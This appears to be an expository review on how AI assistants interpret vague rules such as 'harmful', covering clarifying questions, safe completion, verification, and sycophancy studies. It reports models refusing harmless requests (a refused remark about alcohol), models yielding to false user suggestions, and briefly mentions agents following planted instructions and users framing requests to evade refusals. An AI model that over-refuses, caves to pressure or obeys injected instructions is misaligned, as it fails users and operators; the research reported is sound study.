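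*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a way to deal with unclear rules without asking questions. It observes that legal systems have ways of handling such rules, while the usual methods of training AI models on written rules do not. The proposed method limits how a model may interpret a rule and rewrites rules until models apply them more consistently. But models can apply a rewritten rule consistently and still not do what the operator wants. For example, if the original rule didn't say whether labelled parodies were allowed, a rewrite that forbids them all could be applied consistently, but only the operator could say whether the company wanted that.

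### A purpose that nobody can check

Whether a borderline request is dangerous often depends on who is asking and why, but the assistant usually learns both from the user, who can make them up. Someone who plans to defraud the mayor's followers can claim to be taking a marketing course. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that this is a basic weakness of letting an assistant judge requests by their context.

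CarryOnBench doesn't test dishonest users, because every simulated user had a harmless purpose. But the models had only the users' words to go on, so a dishonest user who gave the same explanations would have received the same replies. Much of the useful content in those replies would have been harmless, because the researchers removed checklist items that could help with misuse. The danger lies in the replies' other content, and some models produced a lot of it.

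To illustrate the objection, suppose that 30 of every 100 users who ask about impersonating the mayor plan a fraud. When asked their purpose, all 70 honest users say they are making a parody, and so do 27 of the 30 dishonest ones. The question exposes only the other three, who are careless or unusually frank. An assistant told "it's a parody" should therefore lower its estimate of fraud only from 30% to about 28% (27 out of 97), and an answer this unreliable is rarely worth asking for.

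Users don't need to lie to get an answer if they can leave things out. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same details about igniting a material used in fireworks. The model refused the suspicious-sounding request but fully answered the one that read like a technical exercise.

A question can still be useful if the answer changes what the assistant provides, not just whether it helps. If the user says he wants a labelled parody, the assistant can explain how to label one and write jokes that nobody would mistake for the mayor's words. A fraudster who gave the same answer would also get a labelled parody, which would be of little use to him. This protection disappears if the assistant simply accepts the answer and then fulfils the original request in full. It is also weak when honest and dishonest users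 need exactly the same information, as with the fireworks request.

Asking for clarification can create a different risk for AI agents that read web pages or files while they work. *ASPI*, a security test of ten models, found that agents waiting for clarification were more likely to follow instructions an attacker had planted.

### Checking who is asking

Wybitul proposes that AI companies rely on checks that are hard to fake. A company would sort sensitive information into categories and decide which credentials a user needs for each. In his example from biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, some laboratory methods require proof of identity, and questions about the surface proteins of viruses require a biosafety certificate. If an unverified user asked about the proteins, the system would refuse and explain how to get access.

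Companies could introduce such checks only for requests that they now refuse. Honest users would then lose nothing, since anyone who didn't want to be checked would receive the same refusal as before. Requiring checks for information that is now freely available would burden honest users too, but it could make it harder for someone to split a dangerous project into many innocent-looking questions. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about disease-causing organisms would affect about 0.85% of requests.

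No experiment had tested the proposal, and Wybitul acknowledges that it has limits. Linking people's identities to their questions threatens their privacy, and some honest researchers live in countries that don't issue the required certificates. A credential is also better evidence of who somebody is than of what they want, so a certified biologist can still have bad intentions, although a record of her identity may deter her.

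Credentials don't suit the mayor's case well because nobody licenses parody. An identity check would make a fraudster easier to trace, but it wouldn't prove that the account was a joke. The operator would also still have to decide which requests need a check.

### Answers that are safe whatever the purpose

An assistant can avoid relying on the user's purpose by giving only help that would be safe for anyone to have. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI call this *safe completion*, which the company used to train GPT-5. Earlier models learned to decide whether a request was acceptable, then comply or refuse. With safe completion, the model learns to judge its own answer. It may answer fully, give general guidance without practical details, or refuse and suggest an alternative.

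During training, the model receives a reward for each answer:

reward = helpfulness × safety.

Both scores run from 0 to 1. In the mayor's case, with invented figures, instructions for an account that could pass as hers might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. An explanation of how platforms require parody accounts to label themselves might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The reward therefore favors the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy.

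The researchers trained two otherwise similar models, one to refuse and one to use safe completion. Human reviewers compared their answers to 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour, some of them harmless. The reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons, and the other model's in 30%. The gains were larger between OpenAI's released models. On requests that could serve good or bad purposes, GPT-5 gave safe answers 9 percentage points more often than the older o3, though the two models also differ in other ways.

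Safe completion addresses much of the objection about dishonest users, because the assistant doesn't have to believe what users say about themselves. But honest users who need the details it leaves out don't get them. For example, a licensed fireworks technician gets the same general advice as an arsonist. Verified access could help the technician, and a clarifying question could help users who need different information rather than more dangerous details.

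The method also needs a standard for what counts as a safe answer. The standard in OpenAI's policy is whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, but "materially" has borderline cases too. An answer is safe on any reading of "harmful" only if it would meet the strictest standard the operator might hold. An overview of the platforms' labelling rules would probably meet that standard, but a finished profile for the parody account might not, so an assistant that doesn't know the operator's view would have to give only the overview.

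Users generally prefer partial answers to refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people rate replies to requests while imagining they had a harmless or malicious motive. General answers without actionable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The imagined motive made almost no difference to ratings, and participants liked full compliance best even when imagining a malicious motive, so their satisfaction is a poor guide to safety. The partial answers were also deliberately vague, with no notice that anything had been withheld, so a user might not realise that the assistant had left out something important.

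### Asking before refusing

Some users say they would like an AI model to ask them a question before it refuses. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 people who use AI models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. One user had told a model that alcohol made him more tired as he got older. The model replied that it couldn't give medical advice and told him to see a doctor. He hadn't asked for advice, and said such replies made him feel the model was no longer on his side. He suggested that it could say what it thought he meant and ask whether that was right.

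Another user discussed prayer and ritual with ChatGPT and was insulted when it told her that it couldn't break curses. She compared asking a clarifying question to politely asking for someone's pronouns. In both cases, the model seems to have misunderstood what the user wanted, and a short question could have corrected the misunderstanding. Neither user was disputing what limits a company should set.

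A clarifying question might have another advantage over a softened refusal, because it lets the user see what the model is unsure about. One interviewed user preferred blunt refusals to gentle changes of subject, which she called "camouflage", because with a blunt refusal she could at least tell that a rule had stopped the model. Safe completion can cause the same confusion unless the assistant says what it has left out, as GPT-5 did in OpenAI's fireworks example.

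The interviews are weak evidence about how well questions would work. The sample was small, the participants were discussing a sensitive kind of conversation, and the researchers took their example refusals largely from online complaints. Participants were also describing what they would like without having tried it. A question about purpose could feel intrusive to some users and make others too confident that the assistant had understood them. Tang and colleagues report that participants recognised the tension with privacy and with the need to stop malicious users.

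One of the professionals said that when a patient mentions suicide, she asks whether the person has a plan, has the means to carry it out, and has tried before, and she becomes more concerned with each yes. Her questions work because she has been trained to respond to each answer. An assistant could question the mayor's impersonator just as methodically about his purpose, his label and his followers, but an instruction to refuse harmful requests doesn't specify which answers should lead to a refusal.

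## Can a clarifying exchange leave people agreeing only in appearance?

Answering a clarifying question can make people feel understood and check the result less carefully, even when the assistant has made a mistake. An assistant may also agree to whatever meaning a user proposes for a vague word, or choose a meaning without mentioning that there was a choice. The user and the assistant then seem to agree, although they may still differ on what the word covers.

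### Two questions before an answer

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how clarifying questions affect what people do afterwards. They gave each of 180 people three everyday decisions from a set of six, which included renting an apartment and buying a smart lock. Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with an open preference. For example, participants had to have the lock installed within a week, but could prefer to do it themselves or pay a fitter.

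Half of the participants got the assistant's answer immediately. In two of the three parts, the assistant first asked the other half about their preferences, then followed those preferences in its answer. Each participant received one answer that met every requirement and two that each broke one. For example, a participant who had chosen to fit the lock herself might get instructions that used a bracket that takes two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find the mistake by comparing the answer with them.

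| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| "The assistant understood what mattered to me" (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All of these differences were statistically significant, but several others weren't. Participants who had answered questions pointed out the planted fault in 30% of faulty answers, compared with 38% for the others. Afterwards, they said they had noticed it in 40% of cases, compared with 50% for the others. The researchers think a larger sample might confirm these two differences. Participants who had answered questions also consulted the assistant's sources about as often as the others and trusted the assistant about as much.

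The questions seem to have made people more willing to accept any answer, without making them worse at telling correct answers from faulty ones. The gap in acceptance between correct and faulty answers was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them. Some of the extra acceptance came from a benefit of the questions, which was that the answers fitted people's preferences better. The share of answers that people wanted to change for reasons of taste fell from 19% to 11%.

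Whether this is a good trade depends partly on how often the assistant is wrong. If 10 answers in 100 are faulty, the acceptance rates in the table imply that people would accept about 14 more correct answers and one more faulty one. Two-thirds of the answers in the experiment were faulty, and at that rate people would accept about 5 more correct answers and 9 more faulty ones per 100.

Participants who answered questions were most likely to accept faults in the parts the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of answers with a fault in one of those parts and 43% of answers with a fault elsewhere. The second figure is close to the 39% for people who weren't asked anything.

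Zheng and colleagues partly attribute this to grounding. When the assistant asks about a part of the decision and visibly uses the reply, that part feels finished and not worth checking again. People may also have read the paragraphs on those parts less critically because the text reflected their own choices, while the paragraph on the third part followed a preference picked at random. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Familiarity with the options might also account for some of the time saved.

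The same thing could happen with the mayor's parody account. Suppose the assistant asks where to put the parody label, and the user says in the profile description. The assistant puts it there but not in the account name, where X's rules also require it. The user sees that the assistant did what he asked, so he may not check the rules.

The questions in the experiment were about preferences, and the requirements weren't vague. For example, a two-week delivery clearly misses a one-week deadline. When the requirement is "nothing harmful", people have no such standard to compare the answer with, so a mistake may be harder to spot. The participants also didn't have to live with their decisions, and might have checked more carefully if they had.

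### Feeling understood

Suppose two reviewers at the operator's company have different cut-offs, one at 5 viewers fooled in 100 and the other at 30. If they discuss only a fake account that fools 60, each may feel understood, and nothing in the conversation will make them suspect that they disagree about less convincing accounts.

In experiments by Marti and colleagues, participants usually guessed that two-thirds of people would agree with them, and they guessed higher only when agreement was nearly universal. A sense of agreement may therefore help people recognise clear cases, but it is little help with disputed ones, where an accurate guess matters most.

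*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (Petrasch and Jucks, 2026) describes an older experiment in which speakers recorded an ambiguous phrase, each with one of four meanings in mind. Both speakers and listeners overestimated how often the listeners would identify the intended meaning. They did so even when the speaker and listener had no language in common.

Petrasch and Jucks then showed 327 students a set of scenes to test whether people expect too much understanding from a chatbot. In one scene, a chatbot tells Hannah that the cafeteria is open. She finds the doors locked and tells the chatbot, in a neutral voice, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria." The chatbot can't know that the doors were locked. Yet when the events suggested sarcasm, participants said 36% of the time that the chatbot had taken the remark as sarcastic, compared with 1% when the events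 suggested sincere thanks. The study had no human listener for comparison, so it doesn't show that people expect more of chatbots than of one another. But an operator who writes "no harmful requests" with parodies in mind could similarly assume that the AI system knows what they meant.

Ratings of understanding can also fail to reflect accuracy over many conversations. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, had 19 people use an emotional support system for two weeks. Fourteen said they valued its clarifying and follow-up questions, but participants' ratings of how well it understood them were only weakly related to how accurately it estimated their emotions. They never saw the estimates, so they may have been rating something else, such as whether the system had grasped their situation.

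### When the user corrects the model

The user can also ask the questions. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, gave five models about 5,100 maths problems, roughly half of which had no solution. One asked how many crayons Faye had if she put −6 of them in each row. The researchers then challenged each answer in three separate ways:

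- "Are you sure?";
- "Are you sure that [the model's answer] is correct?";
- "Shouldn't it be 36?"

The number 36 was never the right answer. A reliable model would keep its right answers under all three challenges, reconsider its wrong ones, and not adopt 36. The table shows results for four of the models, with ranges across the three challenges.

| Model | Right answers kept, solvable problems | Wrong answers repeated, unsolvable problems | Answered 36 to unsolvable problems when the user suggested it |
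|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 73–77% | About as often as otherwise |
| Phi-4 | 97–100% | 77–92% | About 17 times as often |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 43–48% | About 200 times as often |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller version) | 57–69% | 44–51% | About 54 times as often |

GPT-4o resisted the misleading suggestion, but it repeated most of its wrong answers when the user doubted them. DeepSeek changed its answers more often and so gave up many right ones. The fifth model, Mistral, kept 92% of its right answers when the user questioned the specific answer, but only about 63% under the other two wordings of the challenge.

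Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never abandoned a right answer to a solvable maths problem. But when a problem had no solution and the user suggested 36, it answered 36 in 1,127 of 2,600 cases. This may be relevant to vague words, because nothing in a borderline request determines the answer either. If models behave similarly with such requests, users could sway them most easily in the cases where the operator might disagree. This extrapolates from maths, and newer models may behave differently.

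Models do better when they have room to think. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged four small models on multiple-choice questions. When one of them, Qwen3-4B, could write only a short reply, it corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones. With room for about ten times as much text, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%, and its accuracy rose from 66% to about 72%. A challenge improves accuracy overall if

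share of answers right at first < c / (c + k),

where c is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and k is the share of right answers that it abandons. For Qwen3-4B with longer replies, the limit is 0.43 / (0.43 + 0.14), or about 76%, so the challenge helped. Nobody can calculate this for "harmful" until someone with authority over the word has said which answers count as right.

A model can also say that the user is right without changing its answer. OLMo-2 7B, another model Lee tested, opened 80% of its replies with a phrase such as "You're right" but abandoned only 20% of its correct answers. A user who reads only the first line might wrongly think they have persuaded the model.

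Users who argue about what "harmful" means usually give reasons, and these can influence a model more than a challenge without reasons. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested recent models on probability problems. Suggesting a wrong number reduced their performance by 11%, while giving a wrong but plausible justification reduced it by 34%. A developer can't fix this by teaching models to ignore users' arguments, because some of those arguments are good.

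He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, tried to make a model resist pressure without ignoring information. In one test, a user insisted on one answer while a supplied passage supported another. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, followed the passage 44% of the time and the user 22.5% of the time. The researchers then had the model mark which words were pressure and which were information, and adjusted its attention to each. After this change, the model followed the passage 58% of the time and the user 5.5% of the time.

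Telling information from pressure is harder when the word is vague. A remark such as "I'd say a labelled parody isn't harmful" is information about where the user draws the line, but if the question is where the operator draws it, the remark is only pressure.

### Agreeing to everything

An AI model that accepts any meaning a user proposes isn't negotiating. It might agree with one user that labelled parodies are harmless, with another that unlabelled ones are harmless too, and with a third that both are harmful. In the formal model by Noble and colleagues, each of these would count as a shared meaning, because both speakers have asserted it. Yet none of the users would have learned what the operator counts as harmful, since the AI would have accepted any proposal.

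A model is negotiating only if it is willing to accept some proposals and reject others, for reasons other than how hard the other side pushes. A developer could test for empty agreement by proposing opposite meanings of the same word in separate conversations. If the model endorses both, neither endorsement is evidence of real agreement.

### Choosing a meaning silently

A model can also settle a word's meaning without any exchange. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term *ambiguity collapse* for cases in which a model picks one of a word's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the discussion people would normally use to settle it. They describe an American insurance case that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". Kevin Newsom, one of the judges, asked an AI model. It answered that this could be considered landscaping, but other prompts produced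 the opposite answer. Either way, the model presented its answer as fact. A judge who settles the question has to compare definitions and give public reasons, which others can criticise or appeal.

People and institutions routinely settle what ambiguous words mean, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose an interpretation to be useful. They worry more about models because one model may answer millions of people, users tend to treat its reply as final, and there is usually no way to appeal.

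Gur-Arieh and colleagues also question whether making models agree with one another would help. In research they cite, several models judged the same scenarios by written principles and disagreed in 85% of them about what counts as "humanity's benefit". They think unanimous models might be more troubling, because they would hide the fact that there was a choice. An operator still has a reason to want consistency, since two users with identical parodies should get the same treatment. But consistent models could all be applying a standard that no accountable person chose.

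A clarifying question makes the choice explicit, but its wording can still steer the answer. An assistant could ask a reviewer, "Does a clearly labelled joke account count as harmful?" or "Is it harmful to put words in the mayor's mouth without her permission?" Both could describe the same account, and the same reviewer might well answer no to the first and yes to the second. Conrad and Schober had a similar worry about explaining a word such as "abortion" in a survey. The trampoline case shows that wording can reverse a model's answer, but not how easily a model's wording can reverse a person's.

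### Who should have the say?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues fear that the power to decide what contested words mean is passing from judges, juries and affected communities to the companies that build and deploy models. Their most extreme example is xAI's Grok 4. Reporters found that it sometimes searched for posts by xAI's owner, Elon Musk, before answering questions on divisive topics.

This complicates the idea that the operator should decide what "harmful" covers, because the operator is one of those companies. A company can set rules for its own assistant, but that doesn't give it special authority to decide whether a parody harms the mayor. She, her voters and the courts may also have views.

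An assistant can make this difference clear when it explains a refusal. "This service doesn't help with accounts written in a real person's voice" states a rule that someone made and can change. "That would be harmful" presents the company's decision as a fact about the world, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call *normative smuggling*. Stating the rule isn't enough if users have nowhere else to go, for example because a benefits office uses the assistant or most services rely on the same few models. People affected by the rule then also need a way to challenge it.

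It is sometimes better to leave a word unsettled. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that the slogan "we are the 99%" brought together people with different grievances because it didn't spell any of them out. *Avoiding Conflict* also argues that speakers can coordinate without agreeing on concepts, as Ann and Bob did with "blue". Apparent agreement becomes a problem when somebody relies on it in a case where the parties differ.

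### Testing an agreement

In some tasks, a false agreement becomes apparent without anyone checking for it. Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog*, studied 200 online chats in which people helped others with the Ubuntu operating system. In one, the helper assumed that the other person knew how to use a basic command, and learned otherwise only five messages later, when that person asked what to type. Misunderstandings like this disrupted 61% of the chats. An Ubuntu user eventually notices that the computer still isn't working, but an operator may get no such signal and so has to test the agreement deliberately.

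Restating what the parties have agreed is the simplest test of agreement, but it can miss what they left open. *Beyond expert users* (2026) includes a conversation in which GPT-5.2 asked a user 20 questions about films, and 14 of them only went back over requirements the user had already stated. In another example, the model stopped asking once the user said she was flexible about the rest, although several points were still unspecified. A restatement such as "So, nothing harmful" also leaves the agreement open, because it repeats the vague word without settling what it covers.

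Asking for an explanation in different words may reveal more. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts research in which people felt they knew how zips and bicycles worked, but their confidence collapsed when they had to explain them. It also describes an experiment in which people who received explanations of an AI system's behaviour felt they understood the system, but predicted its decisions poorly in new cases.

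This suggests testing an agreed meaning on a case nobody has discussed. The operator and the assistant would each classify it before seeing the other's verdict, because a model that defers easily would match any verdict it was shown. The choice of case also matters. Suppose each party's cut-off is independently and equally likely to be anywhere between 5 and 30 viewers in 100. An account that fools 60 will never reveal a difference. One in the middle of the range will do so half the time, and three spaced evenly across the range will do so 75% of the time. If the parties agree on all three, their cut-offs are at most about 6 viewers apart.

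For users who check too little after answering questions, Zheng and colleagues suggest that the assistant show which requirements it has checked and take extra care over the parts it asked about. It could also ask the user to compare the answer with a specific requirement, such as the installation deadline. They didn't test these ideas, but they cite earlier research in which making people stop and think reduced their overreliance on AI advice, although people liked it less. Even noticing a fault may not be enough, since participants left the paragraph unchanged in 24% of the cases where they later said they had noticed the planted fault.

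Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a way to find cases that people should decide. A model applies several paraphrases of the same policy to a case, and if the verdicts differ, the system sends the case to the people who write the policy. Rhodes's results give this some support, since rewording changed some models' labels far more often for contested conditions than for clear ones. The method wouldn't catch a model that gives the same wrong verdict for every paraphrase. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also suggest, more speculatively, that a model could compare a new case with past decisions and indicate whether it is more like an example the operator allowed or one the operator prohibited.

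## Does an answer about one case settle the next?

When harm can be placed on a single scale, an operator's answer about one borderline case also helps with later ones. Suppose requests have harm scores from 0 to 100, and the assistant knows only that the operator's cut-off is between 40 and 80. It asks whether a request scoring 60 is harmful. "Yes" means the cut-off is 60 or below and "no" means it is above 60, so either answer halves the range. If the assistant always asks about the middle of the remaining range, four questions narrow it from 40 points to 2.5. The table shows this for an operator whose cut-off is 63.

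| Score asked about | Operator's answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Not harmful | 60 to 80 |
| 70 | Harmful | 60 to 70 |
| 65 | Harmful | 60 to 65 |
| 62.5 | Not harmful | 62.5 to 65 |

Without these answers, the assistant's best guess would be the middle of the original range, which would miss the true cut-off by 10 points on average. If requests are evenly spread, the assistant and the operator would disagree on about 100 in every 1,000. After four answers, the average miss falls to about 0.6 points and they disagree on about 6 in 1,000. Reaching the operator's staff may take too much effort for one request, but it takes very little per request if the answer applies to the next thousand.

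The assistant has to choose its questions well to get this result. If the operator instead ruled on requests as they came in, with scores spread randomly between 40 and 80, n rulings would leave an average of 2/(n + 2) of the range unsettled. Four rulings would leave about 13 points, and 30 would leave 2.5.

### Why "harmful" takes more questions

Harm has several dimensions, and the number of questions grows with each one. Suppose the assistant sorts fake accounts by how much money their victims lose (five levels) and by who is impersonated (five groups), then looks for a separate cut-off in each of the 25 combinations. At four questions per combination, it would need to ask 100 questions. Some answers would cover more than one combination, since an account that is harmful when victims lose $50 is presumably harmful when they lose $500. But few operators would answer even 50 questions.

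Answers near the border are also unstable, and the halving method can't correct a wrong one. Suppose the operator's reviewer normally has a cut-off of 63 but is in a strict mood and calls the first request, at 60, harmful. The assistant then searches only below 60. The next three answers are all "not harmful", so the assistant settles on a range of 57.5 to 60. This range is as narrow as the correct one but doesn't contain 63.

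If each answer has a 90% chance of matching the reviewer's usual view, all four will match only 66% of the time. Asking each question on three separate days and taking the majority raises this to 89%, but takes 12 answers. Even 89% is optimistic, because the last questions are the closest to the cut-off, where the reviewer is least consistent. If MacFarlane is right that people often haven't decided on a cut-off, the reviewer may have no usual view to match. Her first answer is then a decision, and the operator has to choose whether to stick to it.

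New kinds of case cause a different problem. The assistant can't rely on rulings about Instagram accounts when somebody asks for a copy of the mayor's voice to use in phone calls. The account and the voice might fool the same share of people, but the operator may object to copying a voice without permission however few people it fools. The assistant's scale measures only the share of people fooled, so it leaves out permission.

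### Agreements between two partners

Psychologists have studied how far agreements about words carry over from one occasion or person to the next, mostly with names for objects. A *conceptual pact* is a temporary agreement to describe an object in a particular way. Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark showed in 1996 that speakers keep to these pacts even when they no longer need them. As Kronmüller and Barr (2015) recount in *Referential precedents in spoken language comprehension*, speakers who saw a car next to a station wagon called it "the sportscar" to tell the two apart. Later, when it was the only car in view, they tended to keep saying "the sportscar", although "the car" would have been enough.

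Metzing and Brennan (2003), in *When conceptual pacts are broken*, tested whether listeners tie an agreed name to the partner they agreed it with. Participants worked with a speaker who was secretly part of the experiment, and the two settled on names such as "the shiny cylinder". Then either the same speaker or a new one referred to the object, using the old name or a new one such as "the silver pipe". Participants responded to the old name equally quickly whoever used it. They were slower to look at the object when the original speaker used a new name than when a newcomer did. When a speaker drops a name they have been using, the change suggests that they mean another object.

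Kronmüller and Barr combined the results of ten eye-tracking experiments and confirmed this effect, though it appeared late in comprehension. They also found that much of the influence of an agreed name doesn't depend on who is speaking. In a 2002 experiment they describe, an established name helped listeners find an object about 1.5 seconds sooner, and the benefit was practically the same when the speaker wasn't the person who had established the name.

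Applying an answer from one partner to another can go wrong because, as Mills and Redeker note, each pair typically develops its own conventions. In the maze game, two pairs could both use "D4" successfully but mean different boxes.

People make some allowance for outsiders. In *Adjusting conceptual pacts in three party conversation* (2014), speakers used longer and more hesitant descriptions when they were also addressing a newcomer. In its second experiment, listeners stopped expecting the agreed terms once the newcomer had joined.

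However, agreeing on a name is easier than ruling on a vague word. Partners use "the sportscar" only to pick out one car, so they never need to agree on whether some other car would count as a sports car. An operator who says that the account parodying the mayor is harmless has settled that case, but the assistant also needs to know whether the next account is harmless.

### Conventions in language models

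Researchers use *repeated reference games* to test whether language models form such agreements. In these games, a speaker describes an image so that a listener can pick it out, and the same images recur (*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, 2025). As the game goes on, human speakers need fewer words and their listeners become more accurate.

By default, models don't reliably settle on shorter descriptions as a conversation goes on. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) cites earlier studies in which models' messages stayed about the same length from start to finish. Its researchers trained models to communicate successfully in fewer words, then had them describe images to people. Over a game with photographs, the trained model's messages became 41% shorter and communication success rose by 16%. With tangrams, abstract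 figures without obvious names, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%.

A later tangram study, *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), found that people and language models can both form conventions, but not with each other. This suggests that the difficulty comes partly from pairing a person with a model. Success by two copies of a model in forming conventions together would therefore be weak evidence that the model can do the same with an operator's staff.

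These games measure whether partners can refer to the same picture with less effort. A model could become very good at this and still apply "harmful" differently from its operator, because shortening a description doesn't involve deciding what else the description covers.

Whether an agreement lasts into the next conversation depends on how developers build the system. The trained models adapted by using the record of their earlier exchanges with a person, which was included in their input. Without that record, a model with ordinary instructions and no memory begins a new conversation without any information about the earlier one. Two people who meet again the next day can usually carry on where they left off. Developers can give an assistant a similar ability by saving what it has agreed and supplying it again later, but they then have to decide whose conversations the agreement should apply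 to.

### One assistant and many users

When the vague word is the user's own, the agreed meaning applies only to that user. If a mother has explained what she means by a "not too violent" bedtime story, the assistant should remember this for her next one. It shouldn't apply her standard to other families, and it may need to ask again if she starts writing a crime novel.

An agreement with a user about what the operator's word means is different. If each user settled the meaning of "harmful" separately with the assistant, it could end up treating identical parodies differently. If it instead kept to the first agreement, the first user to reach one would set the rule for everyone else. A fraudster could then persuade the assistant that unlabelled accounts are harmless, which would help the next user who wanted to target someone.

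The operator's ruling can apply to every user of its service, because the operator is responsible for that service, but it doesn't extend to other operators. A school and a satirical magazine might deploy the same model and reasonably reach opposite decisions about the mayor, so the developer shouldn't turn one operator's answer into a rule for the other. The four questions in the calculation therefore need to be asked once for each operator, and again when that operator's policy changes.

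Users who arrive later are like the newcomer in the three-party experiments, because they weren't there when the operator and the assistant settled what "harmful" meant. The assistant should therefore give them the operator's rule, not just the word.

### Reading the same rules differently

An operator can make its answers available to every conversation by writing them into the instructions, but models often read the same sentence differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* adapted 56 rules from the 2023 version of Anthropic's constitution, the written principles for its Claude models. Five open models judged whether chatbot replies from real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations.

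For a rule that replies must "clearly recognize" a right to equality and fair treatment, at least one of the five models gave a different verdict from the others in 94% of cases. This is probably because most conversations have nothing to do with equality, so the models had to decide whether a reply that never mentions it breaks the rule. The figure was only 21% for a rule about respecting freedom of thought and religion. Both figures are higher than the rate of disagreement between any two models would be, because they count every case with even one dissenter.

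The researchers also used a finer measure, the *entropy* of the verdicts:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the share of models that say a reply complies. H is 0 when all five agree, 0.72 when they split four to one and 0.97 when they split three to two.

They then tried to reduce the disagreement without changing the rules, by telling all five models how to read them. They wrote 12 instructions based on the principles American judges use to interpret statutes. For example, one instruction was to stick to the ordinary meaning of the words, and another was to serve the purpose behind the rule. The table shows the average entropy over 5,000 conversations for the five rules that had divided the models most.

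| Rule, shortened | No reading instruction | Best of 12 | Worst of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Make few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

The best instruction removed between a quarter and a third of the disagreement. No single instruction was best for every rule, and the winners in the table were chosen after the results were known, so an operator choosing in advance would probably gain less. Some instructions also made the models disagree about conversations on which they had previously agreed.

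Choosing how to read a rule also decides what it covers. *Traditional and Computational Canons* reports an experiment with 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 non-lawyers, based on 180 real disputes in which a judge had relied on one principle of interpretation over another. Typically, about three-quarters of participants favoured the same reading, which one of the two principles supported. The court had chosen that reading in four cases out of five. People without special instructions can therefore agree fairly well on disputed words, but a sizeable minority still reads them the other way.

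### Rewriting the rules

Rewriting the rules had a larger effect. The same researchers trained a small model to revise rules, rewarding it for wording that stayed close to the original and led to the same verdict under different readings. They tested the revisions by having one model judge 5,000 conversations under each of the 12 reading instructions. The entropies below measure how much that model's verdicts varied between readings, so they aren't comparable with the disagreement among five models in the previous table.

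| Original rule, shortened | Revised rule, shortened | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Don't promote or condone them | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Respect people's privacy, reputation and property | Don't infringe on them | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Respect freedom of thought and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Minimise threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.41 | 0.03 |
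| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.34 | 0.02 |

Most of the seven people who compared the versions thought these revisions kept the original meaning, but the first three require less than the originals did. A pancake recipe, for example, breaks the original rule on a strict reading because it doesn't oppose torture, but it plainly doesn't promote torture either. The models may agree more partly because replies no longer have to take a stand on subjects that nobody raised. That is probably what the rule's writers wanted, but the models' agreement doesn't prove it.

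In a simpler method, the researchers gave a model some of the conversations that had caused disagreement and asked it to write a clearer rule. The model turned the rule about long-term risks for humanity into a requirement that every reply include an original song or rhyme promoting safety. The new rule is easy to check but no longer serves its original purpose. The researchers conclude that people need to review the final wording.

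### Measuring whether a rule is clear

An operator who has rewritten its rule about impersonation will want to know whether the new wording is any clearer. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose testing it on cases. Several people say whether the rule permits each case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. Someone who answers "permits" and "doesn't prohibit" scores 1, someone who answers the reverse scores 0, and someone whose two answers don't fit together scores 0.5. If x is the average score for a case, then

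disagreement = 4x(1 − x).

A case's ambiguity is 0 when everyone gives the same definite answer and 1 when x is 0.5. The rule's ambiguity is the average over all cases.

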